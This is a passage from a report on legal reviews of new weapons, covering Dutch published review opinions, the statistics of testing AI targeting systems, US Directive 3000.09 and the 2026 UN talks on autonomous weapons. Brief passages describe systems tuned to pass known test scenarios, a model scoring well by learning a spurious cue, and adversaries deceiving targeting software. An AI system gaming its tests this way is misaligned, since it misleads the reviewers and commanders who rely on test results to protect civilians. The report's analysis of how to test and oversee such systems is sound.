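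Readers can even check some of the arithmetic. The working group concluded that the longer-range shell was no less accurate than standard ammunition, but it measured the two differently. It gave a circular error of 150 to 250 metres for standard ammunition, and a probable error of 128 metres in length and 21 metres in width at 39 kilometres for the new shell. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the new shell's figures convert to a circular error of about 130 metres, which supports the working group's conclusion.

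The ministry also left in some awkward passages. In the opinions' section on media and political risks, the working group noted that Dutch artillery fire in the battle of Chora, in Afghanistan, was the subject of a court case, and warned that a longer-range shell might cause concern in that context. A ministry publishing only for show would probably have cut this.

The sources are less reassuring. The working group listed three for the satellite guidance kit, including Wikipedia. Its members may also have seen better evidence and cited only what the public could look up, but the text does not indicate this. An opinion based on public sources is easy to publish because it contains little that only the state knows. For the same reason, it is poor evidence for the third claim, that the test record was adequate.

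The working group did not discuss jamming in either of its opinions on satellite-guided ammunition, and it listed no operational restrictions for either weapon. People living near a possible target might reasonably ask where a shell lands if the enemy blocks its satellite signal. The working group may have had a good answer, but publication at least lets readers see that the opinions don't address the question.

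### What a reader can check in one opinion

The opinion on the laser guidance kit shows both the strengths and limits of publication. The kit, called the Advanced Precision Kill Weapon System, fits the 70 mm rockets that Dutch Apache helicopters fire. The working group described how the kit works and set out the treaty rules on distinguishing civilians from military targets and avoiding excessive civilian harm. It reasoned that a more accurate rocket would make those rules easier to obey. Readers can look up the treaty articles and follow the whole argument.

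According to the US Army's memorandum, the guidance will fail if ground crew set the kit incorrectly while loading the rocket, and the rocket will then fly a different path from an ordinary unguided one. The working group warned that this could turn the rocket into an indiscriminate weapon, which would be unlawful. It normally leaves incompetent use out of a review, but it considered this risk important enough to mention. It approved the kit on the condition that the armed forces adopt "adequate safeguards" to ensure that crews set it carefully and someone checks the settings.

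A published opinion that discloses a fault is much better evidence of care than an assurance that all weapons undergo review, because a careless state would be less likely than a careful one to find the fault, and less likely to publish it.

But the opinion contains no figures on how often crews make the mistake or how far the rocket then strays, and the American memorandum is not attached. The public text does not indicate whether the ministry keeps the figures in a classified annex. It also contains no explanation of what would count as adequate safeguards and no evidence that a helicopter squadron has adopted them.

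The opinion's list of countries that already use the kit includes the Netherlands, as do the lists in the other four opinions on ammunition and guidance kits. Under the 2014 rules, the ministry should consult the working group when it first defines a need and again before it asks manufacturers for quotations. These five reviews appear to have come later than that.

There may be an innocent explanation. The commission may have given earlier advice, or it may have been working through a backlog, since it also reviews weapons already in service if they arrived after 1 January 2000. Even so, the published text lets an outsider ask the ministry when each review took place, which a description of the procedure would not.

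An older, undated opinion on the FN-303, available on the website of the Dutch province of Gelderland, shows how much more a published opinion can contain. The FN-303 is a compressed-air launcher that fires paint and impact projectiles at rioters. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, fired 39 test shots at artificial skin made of chamois leather laid over gelatine, and one shot tore it. The working group concluded that the risk of tearing skin was very small but could not be ruled out at close range.

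A reader can challenge that conclusion using the working group's own figures. According to a footnote, nine shots were fired from three metres, the shortest distance at which the working group allowed troops to fire, and one of them caused the tear. One tear in nine shots is much more worrying than one in 39, although nine shots are too few to give a reliable rate. One of the thresholds the working group cited for tearing skin was 0.1 joules per square millimetre, and the projectile's energy at three metres was above it, at 0.13 to 0.14.

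The working group also admitted that it had neither the data nor the capacity to calculate the risk of internal injury. It approved the launcher anyway, partly because of evidence that rubber bullets and beanbag rounds were more dangerous. It set 15 conditions, including a ban on aiming at the head, neck or groin and a duty to report every use to the commander.

Conditions this specific help outsiders check the fourth claim, that the state obeyed the review. If a soldier fires at somebody's head, a journalist with a video can show that the soldier broke a published condition. If the condition only required "adequate safeguards", nobody outside the squadron could show that it had been broken.

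### Openness on request and the British objection

In other countries, such as Sweden and New Zealand, people can usually read parts of a review only if they ask for them, so they have to know or guess that a review of a particular weapon exists. An American requester also has to get past the freedom-of-information exemption for classified material before seeing any reasoning. Dutch readers can see the reasoning without requesting it, and can then argue about what is missing.

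The UK Ministry of Defence argued in 2016 that national security concerns would always restrict what states could publish, because reviews "inherently deal with classified material" about how weapons perform and how forces use them. The Dutch also accept that security limits what they can publish, but they apply that limit to individual facts, whereas the British apply it to the review as a whole. The accuracy figures for Excalibur suggest that a state can publish a good deal under the Dutch approach.

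The comparison is a little unfair to the British, though, because their reviews draw on trial reports and live-firing results. They may therefore contain more secrets than the Dutch opinions and could lose more through redaction. McClelland's warning was about reviews of that kind. The Dutch opinions show that a redacted review can still be valuable, but not that a government could publish a thorough test record in the same way.

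The opinion on fragmenting ammunition shows the difficulty. The working group advised withholding the chemical composition to protect the manufacturer. But its finding that the ammunition would not cause widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage depended on which metals the rounds contained, so a reader without the composition would have little means of checking it.

### Choosing what to publish

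The state still decides which opinions to release, and each of the six ends with a note that publication needs the minister's consent. A ministry that had done only six of its 25 reviews properly could publish those six and look as careful as one that had done all 25 properly.

Nothing suggests that the Dutch have done this, and the advice to release almost everything is evidence against it. The six opinions also have consecutive numbers, which makes it less likely that somebody picked out the best ones, provided the ministry numbers opinions before deciding which to release. A public list of every opinion, with the subject of each withheld one and the exception that applies, would remove most of the doubt. If even the subject was secret, the list could still include the opinion's number.

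A complete list would omit weapons that never reached a formal opinion. Dutch reviewers warn an armed service early if they expect to refuse a weapon, so there may be no opinion to publish in the hardest cases.

### Why software would be harder

Targeting software might not reach the commission. *Article 36 Reviews* (Boddens Hosang, 2020), a presentation on Dutch practice, defined the "means" under review as devices intended to harm or restrain a target or to be launched at it. Modifications counted if they altered the effect on the target. Software that recommends targets does not clearly fit this definition, and retraining it could change whom a missile hits without changing what the missile does on impact. However, the Dutch have told the GGE that meaningful human control should be important in legal reviews, so they evidently expect to review some autonomous weapons.

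If the commission did review such software, it could not reuse its argument about guided ammunition. A guided shell has much the same explosive effect as an ordinary one, and people still choose the target, so the working group could concentrate on whether the guided shell lands closer to it. A system that identifies targets itself needs a different assessment, because a missile can land exactly where the software directed it and still kill a civilian misidentified as a soldier.

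The check for earlier disclosures would also find less about a targeting model. Several armies use Excalibur, and the American government has published reports on it. The developer of a targeting model has little reason to publish how often it confuses farmers with fighters in poor light, and an enemy could use that information to deceive the model. A published opinion on the model would go out of date with the next significant software update, whereas an opinion on a shell can remain accurate for years.

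The ministry could still publish the legal reasoning, the kinds of test it relied on and some of the conditions, and put the error rates in a classified annex. Outsiders could then judge the lawyers' argument, but they would need someone else to check the evidence behind it.

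## What an AI review must test, and why the test record matters

A lawyer who reviews a new rifle bullet can learn most of what matters from its design, because the bullet's weight, speed and construction largely determine the wound it makes. Testers can check this with a few shots into gelatine, and the soldier decides whom to shoot. When a system identifies targets itself, the main legal question is whom it will attack, which nobody can tell from its design.

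In machine learning, developers collect thousands of labelled images rather than write a rule for recognising a soldier. A training program then adjusts the system's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels. An engineer could print out every number and still be unable to predict how the system would classify a farmer carrying a rake, so the reviewer has to rely on evidence of how the system behaves.

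Bullets need testing too, but testers can use physics to predict results they haven't measured. If a bullet flies straight at 100 metres and at 300, it will almost certainly do so at 200. The Department of Defense warns in its guidance on testing during development that machine-learning systems often react chaotically to small changes in their inputs, and that no underlying theory exists for them. A system that recognises an ambulance at 100 and 300 metres could miss it at 200 because of glare on the windscreen.

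A long run of good results can mislead a reviewer who doesn't know why the system produced them. Such compliance may be "more luck than judgement", as Buchan puts it. Suppose every soldier in the trials wore a helmet and no civilian did. The system could score perfectly by detecting helmets, and later fire on a civilian wearing a cycling helmet.

### From a legal rule to a pass mark

A reviewing authority and its testers have to connect a legal rule to behaviour they can measure, and make sure the evidence still applies after the system is fielded. The table shows, with hypothetical details, how they might do this for Buchan's unmanned vehicle with a machine gun.

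| Step | What the team settles | Armed vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and setting | Where the force will use it, and against whom | Guarding a depot near a village road |
| Legal requirement | Which rule the use could break | Distinction: no attacks on civilians |
| Measurable criterion | What counts as a failure, and how many are too many | Firing at a civilian; fewer than 1 in 100 encounters |
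| Trials and simulation | What evidence would show this | 300 live encounters, plus simulated ones |
| Limits on use | Which settings the evidence covers | Low speed, stable ground, good weather |
| Approval | Who accepts the remaining risk | Named official signs, with the limits attached |
| Monitoring | What the force records in service | Every engagement and near miss |
| Re-review | Which changes reopen the question | Retraining, a new camera, a move to a city |

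Setting a measurable criterion is the hardest step because IHL contains no permitted error rate. One option is to compare the system with trained soldiers doing the same task, but a system with a good average can still have a serious defect. It might mistake civilians for fighters less often than soldiers do and still shoot people who are trying to surrender, whom the law also protects. Testers would need separate trials for people who are surrendering, the wounded and medics, because a good score on farmers doesn't show how the system would treat these groups.

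Proportionality is harder still to test because it depends on the military value of a particular target. Buchan leaves that judgement largely to commanders but expects reviewers to check whether the weapon makes the judgement harder. Testers can help by measuring what a commander would rely on, such as how often the system overlooks civilians near a target.

The team also has to set the pass mark before the trials begin. If it waits for the results, it can choose a mark that the system has already met.

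### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the testers run 300 independent trials, each of them an encounter with civilians, and the vehicle never fires at one. If r is the true rate of wrongful engagements per encounter, the chance of such a clean record is:

(1 − r)^300

| True rate of wrongful engagements | Chance of none in 300 trials |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

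A vehicle that wrongly fires in 1% of encounters therefore has about a 5% chance of getting through all 300 trials. By the usual convention, the clean record rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out 1% or anything lower. If the vehicle went on to meet civilians 5,000 times, a 1% rate would mean about 50 wrongful attacks. (The 95% is not the probability that the system is safe, which also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.)

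Dividing three by the number of clean trials approximates the limit. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials, and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000. A single wrongful engagement in the original 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The word "independent" also matters. If the testers staged ten different scenarios and ran each one 30 times, and the vehicle reacted identically every time a given scenario was run, they have ten independent results, not 300. The true rate across scenarios of that kind could then be as high as 26%.

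The figure also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If 30 of the 300 trials took place in fog, those 30 alone are consistent with a rate of almost 10% in fog. If none took place in snow, the record contains no direct evidence about snow.

Retesting can also spoil the evidence. A developer might make a minor fix after each failed attempt and restart the 300 trials, without ever bringing the true rate below 1%. Over 20 attempts, it would have about a 63% chance of at least one clean run. A reviewer who saw only that run would be badly misled, so the test record has to include the failed attempts.

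All this limits what an outsider can learn when a state announces that a system made no wrongful engagements in testing. That could be true after only 20 trials, which would not rule out a wrongful engagement rate of about 14%. To judge the announcement, someone has to know how many trials there were, how they differed and what happened in the ones that went badly, even if the state can't safely publish those details.

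More random trials won't account for enemies, who look for the conditions in which the system fails. Buchan describes an attacker altering a school bus so that the software takes it for a military transport. Testers can hire people to try such tricks, and a good reviewer would want to know how hard those people tried. But if they fail to fool the system, testers can't calculate a 95% confidence limit from that result, because a future enemy may think of something they didn't.

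### When the evidence goes out of date

An approval for software covers a particular version of it, so the reviewer has to decide which changes require another review.

Buchan rejects the view that states must review AI systems continuously, and would require a new review only after a material change. For example, a cyber tool that defended a force's own networks needs a new review if the force modifies it to pursue attackers into theirs. A change in the state's legal obligations also calls for a new review, even if the weapon stays the same. A 2024 Australian guide that Buchan cites goes further, extending the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including their time in service.

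The two positions differ less in practice than they seem to. Retraining a model on a few hundred new images might have no noticeable effect, or it might leave the model unable to recognise ambulances. Nobody can tell which from the size of the update. A state that reviews only material changes therefore still has to test every change to find out which ones are material.

Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, a previously approved autonomous weapon needs new approval from senior officials if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. All of these except the algorithms can change while the software stays the same. For example, if a vehicle performed well around a desert depot, its legal status becomes doubtful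 when its unit moves to a city.

The directive also requires testing of any changes made after a system's initial operational tests. An undated opinion piece from AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, calls for dropping the requirement to test after every software modification, arguing that it slows improvement and puts the United States at a disadvantage against China. Testing does slow improvement, and no force could stage 300 live trials for every monthly update. But without any retesting, the approval would rest on test results from a model that the force no longer uses.

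A cheaper compromise is to rerun a large set of simulated tests automatically after every update, and to repeat live trials and consult the lawyer again when the results shift or a listed trigger applies. The testers should withhold some of the scenarios from the developer, who might otherwise tune the system to pass them.

Systems that keep learning in service are harder to review because they can develop behaviour that no test covered. The simplest answer is to freeze the model during operations and treat each newly trained version as an update. Otherwise the reviewer would have to approve a learning process before its results exist, and it is hard to see what trials could support that. Freezing also makes it possible to check that the model in the field is the one that passed, which is a cryptographic as well as a legal problem.

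Suppliers often know about changes to a system before the reviewer does. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Goussac and Liivoja compare buying some military AI to buying a service, because the product keeps changing after the sale. Before signing a contract, a ministry that wants a proper review should therefore negotiate for the developer's performance data, notice of every update and the right to run its own tests, because it will have much less leverage afterwards.

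The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) addresses part of this problem. It instructs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system their personnel depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The stated purpose is to protect American forces, but the requirement would also help reviewing lawyers if they are told about the changes.

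Reviewers also can't count on suppliers to restrict how forces use a system. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered AI vendors in January 2026 to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon then took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. If a military can insist on any lawful use, its legal reviewers have to set the limits themselves.

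### Software that only recommends targets

This testing helps only if the software reaches a reviewer. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so a program that recommends targets to an analyst may fall outside it. The directive also exempts semi-autonomous weapons, in which a human operator selects the targets, from senior approval, but it still requires legal review of them.

*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software-driven chain that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. Goussac and Liivoja favour a functional approach, in which the reviewer asks whether international law regulates what the software does and, if so, whether a force can use it in compliance with those rules. The functional approach seems the better starting point for outsiders because it doesn't depend on settling a definition. Tan (2026),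 in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

A test of such software has to include the people who use it. Suppose a program recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. Analysts with plenty of time might catch 80 of the mistakes, leaving 20, while analysts under pressure might catch only 20, leaving 80. A test of the program alone would show the same 10% error rate in both cases, although four times as many wrong targets would get through in the second.

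Reviewing tools one at a time can also miss what happens when a force combines them. Buchan describes how Israel often paired Lavender, which marks suspected militants, with Where's Daddy?, which tracks targets to their homes. An error by Lavender matters more if the strike is then directed at a home, where a family may be present. A review of Lavender that measured only how often it picked the wrong person would have missed this risk.

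### The rules and the people who enforce them

Directive 3000.09 covers testing in more detail than most of the national procedures in SIPRI's compendium. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must go through realistic tests, including against enemies who adapt, until there is "sufficient confidence" that they work as expected. They must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. The directive's policy section doesn't give a figure for sufficient confidence, but the Pentagon's research chief oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

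Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. This approval is separate from the legal review, which the directive requires for both purchases and modifications. Systems exempt from the senior approval include human-supervised ones that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the approval in an "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the defence secretary to give notice of waivers.

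More detailed guidance supplements the directive. The Department of Defense (2024) issued a public manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and a guidebook from the Department of Defense (2025) recommends involving testers from the start of development and supplementing physical tests with mathematical proofs about the software. Outsiders can therefore learn much about how American testing should work, but they have learned far less about particular weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not discuss how it was carrying out the revised review process, despite months of questions.

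On 5 June 2026, the White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The new version was due by 3 September, so the 2023 provisions may no longer apply in full. A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concerns about a rapid update and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it sped up fielding or compressed testing. An annual review could improve safety because the technology changes quickly, but it also gives officials a yearly opportunity to relax the tests.

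Congress has considered making the rules harder to change. Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would write the existing review process into law and specify criteria for testing. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection, and the Pentagon would have to keep a database of failures and near misses. These records would make monitoring much more useful, because a reviewer could compare the error rate in service with the rate in trials. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. When Liang wrote, it was uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

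The United States has been losing capacity to carry out or supervise these tests. The Pentagon's independent office for operational testing sets testing standards under the directive and judges whether systems have met them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink by about half, to roughly 45 people. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to Liang, even though the Senate bill would give it more to do.

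The individual services do much of the testing themselves, so they will still test American weapons after these cuts, but fewer people outside a service will be able to challenge its results. The White House memorandum also calls for a national test range and standard methods for testing AI, but Congress would have to fund the range. An outsider who reads only the directive would miss all this, because a government can cut the staff who enforce its testing rules without changing the rules.

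The United Kingdom's main rulebook is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI from November 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, not only in weapons, and makes a senior officer in each defence organisation responsible for applying it. This could help the ministry's three reviewing lawyers, who rely on others for technical evidence. But an officer whose organisation wants the system is a weaker check than an outside tester.

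Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that Directive 3000.09 showed the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Better tests would address only some of that criticism.

### Whether simulation can be enough

Live trials are slow and expensive, and testers can't expose civilians to live fire. Any serious test programme for an AI-enabled weapon will therefore depend heavily on simulation. Some campaigners against autonomous weapons object that simulation cannot establish how a complex system will behave in a real war, where people, weather and enemies interact in ways no programmer anticipated.

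The arithmetic of the 300 trials supports them up to a point. A million simulated encounters without a failure would bring the statistical limit down to 0.0003%, but only for the simulated world. If the civilians in it never carry shovels or run towards gunfire to find their children, the million runs contain no evidence about people who do. The Pentagon itself has warned of chaotic responses to small changes, so a small difference between a simulated street and a real one could matter a great deal.

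Testers can check a simulator by having it predict the results of live trials before they take place. If it predicts two failures in 300 trials and the testers see 15, they know not to trust it. If the predictions hold, the testers have good reason to trust the simulator in similar conditions, though not in very different ones.

Defenders of legal reviews reply that reviewers don't have to show that a weapon is safe everywhere. When the evidence is weak, Buchan suggests restricting the system to defensive use, keeping it in stable and predictable environments, or requiring direct human control throughout. A narrower use leaves fewer situations to test, so the same number of trials covers them better. If such limits are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may have to reject the system.

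This reply is convincing for some systems. Israel's Iron Dome, which Buchan uses as an example of an autonomous weapon, intercepts rockets and mortar shells. Their flight follows well-understood physics, though the system also has to judge where debris will fall. Simulation can cover much of this, and live interceptions provide a check on the simulations. The reply is much less convincing for an armed robot that patrols a street and has to tell a fighter from a frightened teenager. No one has a comparable theory of how people behave under fire, and restricting the robot to uses for which the evidence is sufficient might leave it with little military use.

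The limits must also work in practice. Engineers can build a speed limit into the armed vehicle and test it, but a "good weather" limit works only if a sensor or a soldier notices that conditions have changed and the vehicle then stops. The reviewer also needs evidence that this will happen, including trials in which the weather turns bad halfway through.

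## Proposals for openness between states

For more than twenty years, governments, researchers and campaigners have proposed ways for states to tell one another more about their weapons reviews. Nearly all the proposals concern how states conduct reviews. A few would also open results to outsiders, but states at the UN talks have not adopted any of those.

### Exchanges among reviewers

In 2003 the International Red Cross conference invited states that already had review procedures to work with the ICRC on a voluntary exchange of experience. A state could accept this invitation fully without mentioning any weapon. In its 2021 factsheet, the ICRC went considerably further by asking for substantive results where feasible.

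SIPRI proposed in 2015 that states share more about how they review autonomous weapons, partly so that states without a procedure would have something to copy. The same year, the United Kingdom brought fourteen states together to compare practice. Dienelt counted only thirteen states that had publicly confirmed a review mechanism by 2018, so at least one state at the meeting either had no procedure or had not announced it. Such a state can learn a lot from a meeting like this, but very little of the information reaches the public.

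In a joint paper to the GGE in 2017, the Netherlands and Switzerland favoured voluntary exchanges of information and good practice.

The longest-running exchange is a series of expert meetings that the Australian government organised with the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security (APILS). Experts met in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in March 2025, with the aim of improving reviews through voluntary sharing. Government experts spent the first day of the two-day Geneva meeting presenting their national practice. A lawyer may admit a difficulty more readily to a few dozen colleagues than to a UN conference. But readers of the published summary cannot question the speakers or ask to see a review that followed the procedure they described.

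Other researchers have tried to identify good practices from what states had already made public, as Sanders and Cavdarski did with a decade of submissions to the UN talks. Outsiders can then compare a state's procedure with a list of these practices. If most experienced reviewers ask for the results of failed trials, for instance, a journalist can ask why a particular ministry doesn't.

### Information for the public

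The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in 2023, is aimed at a wider audience. More than fifty states have endorsed it. They agree to use measures such as legal reviews to keep their military AI within the law, and to release appropriate information about how they are carrying out the declaration. It applies to military AI in general, so it can cover targeting software that the UN talks on autonomous weapons leave out. But the declaration isn't binding, and each state decides what information is appropriate to release.

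States can already publish such information through the United Nations. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) runs the AI Policy Portal, an online collection of national policies on AI in defence, though it depends on what governments choose to publish. States can also file papers with the GGE, as Australia did in 2018 when it described its review procedure. The UN disarmament office's list of documents for the group's 2026 meetings (UNODA, 2026) contains working papers from only two states, Egypt and Türkiye, which suggests that a shortage of places to publish is not the main obstacle.

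UNIDIR also ran four workshops for delegates during the GGE's final session. In each workshop, delegates worked through a realistic but fictional use of an autonomous weapon and answered questions about IHL. States could take this further by publishing their own reviewers' answers to the same scenario. Outsiders would see how strictly each state reads the law without learning anything about a real weapon. However, a state could prepare a good answer and still review its own weapons carelessly.

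The campaign group Article 36 and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic have argued that states should publish the results of their reviews as well as their procedures, and that independent bodies should have a role. An independent body with access to the review file could check whether the state followed its published procedure, a check that none of the exchanges among reviewers allows.

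| Proposal | What states would share | With whom | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Cross conference, 2003 | Experience with review procedures | The ICRC and other states | Voluntary |
| SIPRI, 2015 | How they review autonomous weapons | Mainly other states | Voluntary |
| British forum, 2015 | Review practice | Fourteen states | Voluntary |
| Netherlands and Switzerland, 2017 | Information and good practice | States in the GGE | Voluntary |
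| Article 36 and the Harvard clinic | Certain results, as well as procedures | The public and independent bodies | Would need new rules to bind states |
| ICRC factsheet, 2021 | Procedures and, where feasible, results | Mainly other states | Voluntary |
| US-led declaration, 2023 | "Appropriate" information on implementation | The public | Political promise |
| Expert meetings, 2023–2025 | National practice | Participants, then readers of a summary | Voluntary |
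| Good-practices research | Nothing beyond existing public statements | Anyone | None |
| UNIDIR portal | Published policies | Anyone | Voluntary |

### The review clause in the UN talks

The GGE's task from 2024 to 2026 was to agree on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). It works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text", a draft that changed as the talks went on.

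The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (version of 18 December 2025) advises states to conduct legal reviews before they deploy a lethal autonomous weapon system. It also encourages "the voluntary exchange of relevant practices between States", bearing in mind national security and commercial restrictions on proprietary information.

The GGE's 2019 report had already suggested that a voluntary exchange of best practices could be beneficial, subject to the same two limits as the 2025 draft. The draft goes further by encouraging the exchange. It concerns practices, so a state could do everything the draft encourages by explaining its procedure, even if it withheld every finding.

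According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants in the talks objected that the draft only recommended legal reviews, testing and training when it should have required them. By the group's last session, which began on 31 August 2026, the draft said that states "must" conduct reviews in accordance with their legal obligations. This wording would not create a duty to review weapons for a state that did not already have one.

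The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of automatic and unofficial transcripts, records the debate over the clause. On 2 September the British delegate was content to bring the sentence on reviews closer to a principle that states had adopted in 2019. The United Kingdom valued the clause particularly for the exchange of practice, through which states could "build international confidence in the standards applied to legal reviews". This fits the British ministry's position in 2016, when it was willing to describe its procedure but thought security would always limit what it could publish from the reviews themselves.

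Ukraine supported the clause for a different reason. Its delegate pointed out that some states outside Additional Protocol I have effective review procedures while some parties have none, and called weapons review an "emerging standard" that the text could help develop. Ukraine also wanted tests to reproduce the actual circumstances of use. This is notable because a state adapting weapons during a war might have reason to resist such tests, although it doesn't show how Ukraine reviews its own drones.

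The next day the chair reworded the clause to take account of states' differing obligations, as he explained that morning, according to the United Nations transcript. In the afternoon, according to a second United Nations transcript, some states still sought to limit the clause. The United States wanted to delete "must". Türkiye, which is not a party to the Protocol, objected to words taken from Article 36 and asked to restore "as appropriate". India asked to add "existing" before "obligations", which would have made it even clearer that the clause created no new ones.

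A separate provision, which called for a review when changes to a system affected how it selects and attacks targets, was more contentious. The United States said it could not accept this provision, even though its own Directive 3000.09 requires legal review of modifications. It may have objected mostly to the wording, since Brazil recalled that the United States had earlier suggested an alternative. The provision matters a great deal for AI because a state that reviewed only the first version of a system could truthfully tell outsiders that the system had passed, long after retraining had changed it.

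Nobody spoke against sharing practices in that afternoon's debate on the clause. Delegates could easily agree to this because it committed them to very little.

### What changed by the time of adoption

When Türkiye spoke about the clause on the afternoon of 4 September, the clause was paragraph 37 and still contained "must". The chair then stopped the clock, which in diplomacy lets a meeting run late without formally missing its deadline, and called the delegates back for 7.30 that evening. The group adopted its report in a session that ended early on 5 September, though the official date is the 4th. Editing continued until the end, so the report itself (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) is the source to cite for the clause's final wording.

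In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch lists several things cut from the report before its adoption and blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening it. The table compares the December draft with these cuts and the final week's debate.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to review | States "should" review, in addition to their legal obligations | States "must" review, in accordance with their obligations, as of the afternoon of 4 September |
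| Changes to existing systems | Review if the impact on targeting or expected effects is "significant" | Chair preferred "material"; the United States rejected the provision on 3 September |
| Exchange of practice | Encouraged, within security and commercial limits | Championed by the United Kingdom; unopposed in the debate of 3 September |
| Making or acquiring LAWS that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain", with exceptions for training and countermeasures | Chair removed the paragraph on 3 September |
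| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at both stages | References removed from the adopted report |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | None of these terms appears | Added to drafts during 2026, then removed from the adopted report |

Human Rights Watch adds that the report now refers only to IHL where earlier drafts referred to all international law. If that change extends to the review clause, the clause requires less than Article 36, which also requires parties to check a weapon against human rights law and their other treaties.

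The loss of traceability may matter most to outsiders. The British delegate explained that the term generally means being able to reconstruct a system's history, the data behind it and the logic of its decisions. Israel had questioned what standard the word set and how it related to IHL, and backed an American proposal to delete the sub-paragraph containing it. Pakistan replied that it could not see how states could ensure accountability without traceability.

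Pakistan had the better argument, at least about reviews. If a force doesn't record what a system detected and why it fired, even an inspector with full access to secrets may be unable to tell whether the system behaved as it did in trials. APILS and Utrecht University had suggested a modest alternative, under which states would keep records, such as operational logs, that let them review how a weapon functioned. A state could keep these logs without showing them to anyone abroad, and they would be available if it later allowed an audit.

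The report's description of an autonomous weapon also affects which systems states might discuss. Paragraph 25 covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) warns that this could include sensors and analytical software merely because they might feed into an autonomous attack, and could subject them to mandatory review under Article 36. Outsiders would then have more systems to ask about. A program that only recommends targets would still seem to fall outside the description, unless it was connected to a weapon that could fire without a person's approval.

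### Türkiye's limits on sharing

On 4 September, before joining the consensus, Türkiye stated how it understood the report. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said the report should not be read as requiring states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets". Türkiye also understood that each state would conduct the reviews in paragraph 37 according to its own obligations, and that the text would create no new ones. Türkiye asked for the statement to appear in the record and on the convention's website, and the chair agreed.

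He agreed to record the statement, but that did not make it the group's shared interpretation. It is still a useful guide to what some governments fear. Türkiye was ruling out a demand that the December draft did not make. The draft asked only for a voluntary exchange of practices and explicitly protected proprietary information.

Source code would also be less useful to an outsider than it sounds, because it seldom reveals whom a machine-learning system would attack. Training data could reveal more. An expert who saw that only the soldiers in the images wore helmets would know to test whether the system mistakes cyclists for soldiers. But the images could also show an enemy which vehicles and uniforms the system had not been trained on, so a state has a strong reason to keep them secret. Results from well-designed trials would usually be more useful to an outsider than either source code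 or training data. Türkiye's list doesn't mention test results, though they may well count as proprietary.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The UN transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records a preparatory meeting in September, where the GGE's chair explained the two recommendations it had made to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. The conference should consider and endorse the elements in the GGE's report, and decide by consensus how the work would continue. Austria warned that another mandate merely to deliberate would settle none of the outstanding issues, and it wanted to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" of the law. Russia, speaking earlier, saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted states to decide for themselves how to exercise human control.

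The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposed mandate became weaker overnight. At about two in the morning, the proposal was still to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

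JURIST reports that, as a result of the conference, the GGE will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will then decide whether it should bind them. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Foulkes (2026) reports in *Killer robots* that humanitarian groups warned that military AI was advancing far faster than diplomacy.

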